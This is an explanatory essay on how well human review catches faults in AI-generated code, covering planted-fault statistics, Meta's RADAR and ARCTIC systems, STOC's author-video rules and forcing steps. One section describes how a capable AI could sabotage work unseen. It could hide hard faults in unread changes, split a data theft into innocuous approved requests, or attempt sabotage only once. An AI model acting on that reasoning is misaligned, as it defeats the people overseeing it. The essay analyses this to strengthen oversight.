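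"Human review" can mean that authors check their own AI-generated work, as at Debian, or that a colleague checks it. Defra asks for human review of all AI-generated code and a second reviewer where security is critical. Someone could agree with Debian that contributors must read what they submit and still agree with Monperrus that a colleague needn't read it again.

To justify merging code unread, companies would need to show that serious faults don't become more common. A convincing test would randomly assign changes to AI review alone or to AI review plus a person, then count the bugs and security holes that surface over the following year or more. It would also have to check whether the team can still repair its own system. Even if a company merges 10,000 unread changes without a disaster, the true rate of disasters could still be as high as about 3 in 10,000.

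Defenders of human review would need the opposite result from the same trial. They would have to show not only that AI reviewers make mistakes, but that people catch a worthwhile number of them under normal time pressure, and that developers couldn't prevent more harm by spending those hours on something else, such as writing better tests. This result is possible, because people had caught some bugs in the benchmark that the best agent missed. Neither side has published such a trial.

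### Why a harmful AI differs from a bug

A trial like that would show how well people catch ordinary bugs. AI safety also depends on whether they would catch a capable AI doing something harmful, such as planting a security hole or copying confidential data.

Average detection rates from experiments with planted bugs can greatly overstate how often reviewers would catch deliberate sabotage. A reviewer who catches 90 percent of easy faults and 30 percent of hard ones will catch 60 percent of ordinary bugs if half of them are hard. But an AI sabotaging the code would insert a hard fault, so the relevant figure is 30 percent. If the AI could also predict which changes nobody would read, it could put the fault there, and the reviewer's skill would be irrelevant.

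Harm may also be invisible in any single item. A user might approve one request to read a customer list, another to compress a file and a third to upload it, because each is normal on its own. Only the sequence shows that the agent is sending the customer list to a stranger. Studies in which people look for a faulty line of code don't test whether reviewers can spot harm across a series of requests.

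The consequences differ too. A team that finds a postage bug a week later can fix it and refund the customers, but it can't undo a data theft. So for some actions, a person has to notice the problem before approving them.

In other ways, a harmful AI may be easier to catch. A command to delete every backup is easier to notice than a rounding error. Catching sabotage can also do far more good than catching a bug, because it gives people a reason to investigate everything else the AI has done. If people have a 13 percent chance of catching each attempt, and the attempts are independent, they have about a 75 percent chance of catching at least one in ten (1 − 0.87¹⁰). An AI that expects this may try only once, or wait for an opportunity where one attempt is enough.

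Reviewers' failures on ordinary code are better evidence for AI safety than their successes. If reviewers miss ordinary bugs because they have no time to read the code, they will probably miss well-hidden sabotage for the same reason. Catching most ordinary bugs shows that reviewers read carefully and understand the code, but it doesn't test them against an author who is trying to fool them.

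## Which changes to the process make human review work better?

Few trials have measured whether changing the review process helps people catch more faults. The best-tested change is making people think before they rely on the AI's answer. In one experiment, this helped people accept fewer of the AI's mistakes but did not make their decisions more accurate overall. Letting low-risk work skip human review saves a lot of time and looks safe so far, though nobody has tested it with a fair comparison. Most other ideas are based on what reviewers expect to help.

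| Change | What researchers have measured |
|---|---|
| Judging before seeing the AI's answer | Accuracy, in randomised experiments |
| Planting known faults | How many faults people catch, but not whether planting improves review |
| Spending attention by risk | Failures and reversals, without a random comparison |
| Making authors show they understand | No outcomes yet |
| Changing what reviewers see | A few outcomes without a random comparison, and opinions |
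| Rotation, workload caps and practice without AI | No outcomes yet for people who review AI's work |

Two other changes have some experimental support. People made fewer errors in a flight simulator when researchers held them accountable for accuracy, and private AI feedback led some peer reviewers to write clearer reviews.

### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

An AI's wrong answer can mislead even experts who see it before making their own judgment. Sánchez describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions that they thought came from an AI. The least experienced radiologists rated 80 percent of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 20 percent when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82 and 46 percent.

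A "cognitive forcing function" is a step that makes people stop and think before they accept an answer. For example, a reviewer of the shop app's postage code might have to write down any concerns before seeing the AI's comments.

*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three such steps with 199 people online. Participants looked at pictures of meals and picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate, with advice from a simulated AI that was right 75 percent of the time. In the first, participants answered before seeing the AI's suggestion and could then change their answer. In the second, they waited 30 seconds for the suggestion, and in the third, they had to click to see it.

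| Share of answers that were right | No AI | AI's suggestion shown at once | AI's suggestion with a forcing step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions the AI got wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| All questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |

The forcing steps more than tripled people's success on the questions the AI got wrong, though people with no AI still did much better on those. Overall scores hardly differed, which implies the forcing steps also led people to reject some good advice. On the questions the AI got right, the figures work out at about 72 percent correct when the suggestion appeared at once and 67 percent with a forcing step. Answering first did no better than waiting or clicking, so the experiment is stronger evidence for making people pause than for having them record a judgement.

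Later results are mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 people in which three forcing steps did not reduce the influence of biased AI advice on judgements of psychiatric patients' risk of violence.

In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 70 US doctors to use an AI from the start of a case or only after making their own diagnosis. Those who used it from the start averaged 85 percent and the others averaged 82 percent, a difference that could be due to chance. But the first group did significantly better on the final diagnosis and next steps. The AI alone scored nearly 90 percent and doctors without it scored 75 percent, so moving towards its answer usually helped.

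When doctors in the trial asked an AI for a second opinion, they pasted in their own answers along with the case. The researchers saw signs that these answers influenced the AI, even though it had instructions to analyse the case independently first. A reviewer who wants an independent check should therefore leave their own verdict out of the request.

People can also cling to their first answer. In *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026), doctors diagnosed alone and then saw an AI's suggestions. They corrected only 35 to 47 percent of their initial errors.

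Reviewers take longer when they judge a case before seeing the AI's comments. In Everett and colleagues' trial, judging first added about a minute to a case of ten or eleven minutes, a difference that could be due to chance. It added about a minute and a half when the researchers left out doctors who had not followed the instructions. Participants in the 2021 experiment found the forcing steps more complex, and they tended to like and trust the AI less under the designs in which they best resisted its mistakes. A busy reviewer may therefore write "no concerns" just to unlock the AI's comments.

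The step makes most sense where the AI is often wrong or where the reviewer's main job is to be independent. It also gives an employer a record of what the reviewer would have found alone.

### Planting known faults

A company can't easily tell careful review from rubber-stamping, because it can count approvals but not the faults that every reviewer missed. Planting faults solves this, because the company knows how many it planted. Airport security software does something similar. It inserts images of weapons into X-rays of real bags, then alerts the screener to any they missed. A software team could plant a bug in a pull request and have the system remove it before the code is merged.

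Suppose a team plants 20 bugs over a few months and its reviewers catch 12. The estimated catch rate is 12/20, or 60 percent, but so few bugs leave a lot of room for luck. A standard formula for the range, the Wilson interval, is

(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the share of planted bugs caught (0.60), n is the number planted (20), and z is 1.96 for a 95 percent interval. This gives (0.696 ± 0.235) / 1.192, or roughly 39 to 78 percent, so the reviewers may catch most bugs or fewer than half. If they caught 60 of 100, the range would narrow to between 50 and 69 percent.

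The result also gives a rough estimate of how many real bugs remain. If the reviewers found 30 real bugs in the same code, and real bugs were as easy to find as the planted ones, the code contained about 30 / 0.60 = 50 real bugs, and the reviewers missed about 20. Across the full range for the catch rate, they could have missed between about 8 and 48.

Twenty bugs are also too few to show whether a new process works. Detecting a rise in the catch rate from 60 to 75 percent would take about 150 planted bugs before the change and 150 after it.

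Testing whether reviewers catch rare, serious faults takes many more trials. If only one planted bug in 20 is a serious security hole, the team has to plant 400 bugs to test reviewers on 20 such holes. For the team to be fairly sure that reviewers miss fewer than 1 percent of these holes, they would have to catch about 300 in a row, since reviewers who miss exactly 1 percent would still have about a 5 percent chance of doing that (0.99³⁰⁰).

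If the team plants serious faults more often, they will no longer be rare. Given the low-prevalence effect, reviewers who expect a security hole every week may look harder than if they expected one every five years. The extra vigilance is useful, but it makes the measured catch rate overstate how often reviewers catch real faults. If the team plants a fault in only one of every 1,000 changes, it needs 20,000 changes to get 20 trials.

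Planted faults may also be easier to find than real ones, because someone had to think of them and they may look out of place in the surrounding code. Suppose reviewers catch 90 percent of easy faults and 30 percent of hard ones. If 80 percent of the planted faults are easy but only half of the real ones are, reviewers will catch 78 percent of the planted faults and 60 percent of the real ones. Reusing old bugs that got past review would make the test more realistic.

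Researchers have mostly used planted faults in one-off experiments. There seems to be no published trial of planting them regularly in everyday code review. The practice would take reviewers' time, and a planted bug that reached customers would do harm. It could also make reviewers feel spied on, so it would be worth keeping Fagan's rule that managers should never use inspection results to appraise programmers.

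### Spending attention by risk

Overloaded reviewers may skim the few dangerous changes along with the many harmless ones. At Meta, code changes per developer rose 51 percent within a year, and AI agents accounted for over 80 percent of that growth. The changes people submitted also roughly doubled in size, and fewer got a review within 24 hours.

Adams, Banga and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta*, describe the company's response, a system called RADAR that approves some changes without human review. It handles changes by Meta's coding agent in five steps:

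1. RADAR checks the agent's record on that type of task, such as removing unused code. Over the past 60 days, the task must have caused no production incidents (failures in live services) and few reverts or human rejections. There is also a daily limit on each task.
2. Fixed rules send some changes to a person, including changes to open-source code.
3. A model that predicts production incidents scores the risk. Changes from trusted tasks pass if they are among the safest 50 percent, and others if they are among the safest 20 percent.
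4. A language model reads the code and has to classify every part as safe, with a confidence of at least 8 out of 10.
5. The change merges after a delay, during which a person can still reject it.

For code that people write, RADAR normally lets authors merge only the safest 5 percent of changes without waiting for a colleague's review. A colleague reviews some of these later, and the rest need no human review. RADAR's rules are loosest for edits that follow a fixed recipe without a language model. Once people have approved the recipe, RADAR doesn't use AI to examine each edit.

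RADAR had reviewed 535,290 changes and merged 331,720 of them. The changes it reviewed had a third of the revert rate of other changes and a fiftieth of the incident rate. Their median review time was 35 percent shorter than that of changes people reviewed. Adams and colleagues also report a reduction of "over 330%" in the median time to close a change. That figure can't be right as printed, because a time can't fall by more than 100 percent.

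RADAR deliberately picks safe changes, so its low incident rate doesn't prove that it reviews as well as people do. In an example from Adams and colleagues, flagging the riskiest 10 percent of changes catches 60 percent of those that cause incidents. The other 90 percent of changes cause 40 percent of the incidents, so their incident rate is about one fourteenth that of the flagged changes, (40/90) / (60/10). Sorting alone could therefore explain much of RADAR's low rate. Meta's experts also examined the actual incidents and apparently concluded that human reviewers would not have caught any of them, but they judged this in hindsight.

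Meta later relaxed a risk limit from the safest 25 percent of changes to the safest 50 percent, after which RADAR approved about 60 percent of eligible changes. Adams and colleagues say the looser limit didn't make the system less safe. But they give revert and incident rates only for all the changes together, so readers can't compare the rates before and after.

In a fairer test, Meta would also send a random tenth of the changes that RADAR approves to human reviewers and count the serious faults they find. If the reviewers found almost none, Meta would have good evidence that people can safely skip reviewing these changes.

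The argument also depends on people reviewing risky changes better once they have fewer safe ones to read, which Adams and colleagues did not measure. They acknowledge that teams learn less about code that nobody reviews, but they think the loss is small while RADAR handles mostly routine work. The risk model was trained on accidents, so it may miss sabotage that looks like a routine clean-up.

### Making authors show they understand

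Reviewers waste time on work that its own author can't explain. STOC, the conference on theoretical computer science, changed its rules for 2027 because AI lets people solve important problems without understanding them. STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* describes the changes:

- Nobody can be an author on more than five submissions.
- Authors' names appear on their submissions, so that they stand behind the work.
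- All submissions are public, which should discourage unfinished drafts and lets reviewers use AI without breaching confidentiality.
- Every submission needs a video in which an author explains the paper.
- Authors and reviewers can use language models but should disclose how they used them.

According to STOC's *Author Video Instructions*, an author's video should last 20 to 30 minutes and explain the proof's main ideas and what made it difficult. AI can help with the slides, but an author has to be visible and give the talk. Reviewers don't have to watch the video, but they can reject a paper for a poor talk without considering the paper's technical merits.

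The organisers call these rules experiments, and they won't announce which papers they have accepted until February 2027. The early evidence on volume isn't encouraging. STOC lists 1,665 submissions, about twice as many as in each of the previous two years and slightly more than the 1,200 to 1,600 the committee had thought reasonable to expect. There might have been more without the limit, but a limit of five only affects people who would have submitted six or more, so it doesn't reduce submissions from newcomers with one paper each.

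ICLR set looser limits for 2027: 20 papers per author, or only one for anyone who had never published at a major conference in AI or a related field. By STOC's count, ICLR's submissions still tripled to 60,000.

The video may help reviewers more, since an author who doesn't understand a proof will probably struggle to talk about it for 20 minutes. But an author can rehearse an AI-written script and never has to answer a question. A short live interview would be harder to fake but would take more of everyone's time.

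Watching every video once would take about 690 hours, or seven hours for each of the 99 committee members. The time authors spend depends on how much they polish their videos. Huiberts (2026), in *The STOC Video*, describes spending half a week on a video for an earlier STOC, though the 2027 rules don't ask for that much polish. The rules could also hurt good researchers who are nervous speakers, and naming authors could lead reviewers to favour famous ones.

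Developers also like the idea of moving work back to the author. In a survey by Newman and colleagues, they most often chose having authors review their own pull requests before submission.

### Changing what reviewers see

A reviewer usually sees which lines changed, but not what the author asked an AI agent to do. The agent may have solved the wrong problem or changed something nobody mentioned. *From Code Review to Code Critique* (Maddila, Rashik and colleagues, 2026) describes a second Meta system, ARCTIC, designed to reveal such problems.

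One AI model infers the author's intent from sources such as the conversation with the agent, without access to the code. Another describes what the code does, without access to the conversation. A third compares the inferred intent with the description and scores the "drift" between them from 0 to 100. For example, if a developer asked only for a new postage rate and the agent also removed a check on addresses, the score should be high. A separate "spotlight" picks out the parts of the change that most need a person's attention.

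On 118 test changes, the drift score differed from human scores by about 10 points on average. It was good at identifying very high and very low drift but poor at telling moderate from significant drift.

Maddila and colleagues then looked at how authors revised their changes from one version to the next. Drift fell by 5.76 points more among the 94 changes whose authors could see the score than among 99 others. This is weak evidence that the score helps, because authors chose whether to use the page that displayed it and the difference was borderline significant. The researchers also measured success with the drift score itself, so the result doesn't show that the code had fewer bugs.

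In changes where human reviewers had found real problems, one of the spotlight's top five findings pointed to the right place only 9.8 percent of the time. That was three times as often as Meta's existing AI reviewer, but a person who read only the highlighted code would still usually miss the problem.

Meta also used these signals to let some authors approve their own changes. If drift was low and the spotlight found nothing, an author could confirm that the change was correct and merge it before any colleague reviewed it. Maddila and colleagues emphasise that nobody had traced a defect to these changes. But authors or their colleagues reverted 0.33 percent of them, compared with 0.17 percent of ordinary changes. The difference could be chance, because 0.33 percent is about one revert in 300 changes and the paper doesn't say how many changes authors approved themselves. Still, changes that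 a system has picked as safe should be reverted less often than average, as RADAR's were.

In *Trust-Calibrated Code Review*, Heander, Sergeyuk and colleagues (2026) asked developers to design a better display. The 17 practitioners in their workshops worried most about how far to trust each part of an AI's work, because agents present unreliable code as confidently as sound code. The resulting design lets a reviewer start with an overview, move to individual files and then examine small groups of related changes. It marks files and lines as riskier if people have rarely changed them before, and an AI "judge" adds red, yellow and green lights.

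The researchers showed an animated demonstration to 43 practitioners. The three levels of the design scored between 3.50 and 3.91 on a five-point scale, and 63 percent of respondents expected it to reduce their reviewing effort. About a third had taken part in the earlier workshops, so they may have been rating their own ideas. The researchers discarded 54 other responses that appeared to come from language models.

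Nobody reviewed real code with the design, so we don't know whether it helps people find faults. Its main risk is that reviewers may treat a green light as proof that somebody has checked the code, a problem familiar from research on automated marks.

### Rotation, workload caps and practice without AI

Reviewers get tired if they review for too long, and they may lose the skills they need if reviewing is all they do. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that employers rotate overseers to protect their attention, train them to notice fatigue and give them ways to keep their skills. They base these proposals on older research about automation, and there seem to be no trials with people who review AI's work. IBM's two-hour limit on code inspections is one precedent for capping reviewers' workload.

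A cap on reviewers' workload only helps if the company has a way to handle the work that exceeds it. Suppose ten reviewers each stop after five hours a week, and 310 pull requests arrive that need 15 minutes each. The reviewers have 50 hours, enough for 200 of them. The other 110 must wait, merge without human review or never get written. A cap therefore forces a company either to sort changes by risk or to produce code more slowly. Many companies will find both options unattractive, but without a cap, reviewers may skim some changes and so decide which get less scrutiny without telling anyone.

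Rotating reviewers between projects every month could make each review slower or shallower, because unfamiliar code takes longer to review. Rotating them between writing and reviewing code within the same project would avoid most of this problem, and would also give them practice at writing the kind of code they review.

It isn't clear how much reviewers need to practice without AI, since the Polish and Norwegian colonoscopy studies disagree about whether experienced doctors lose skill at all. A team could occasionally have reviewers examine changes containing planted bugs without using AI. This would give them practice and show, over a year or two, whether they were getting worse.
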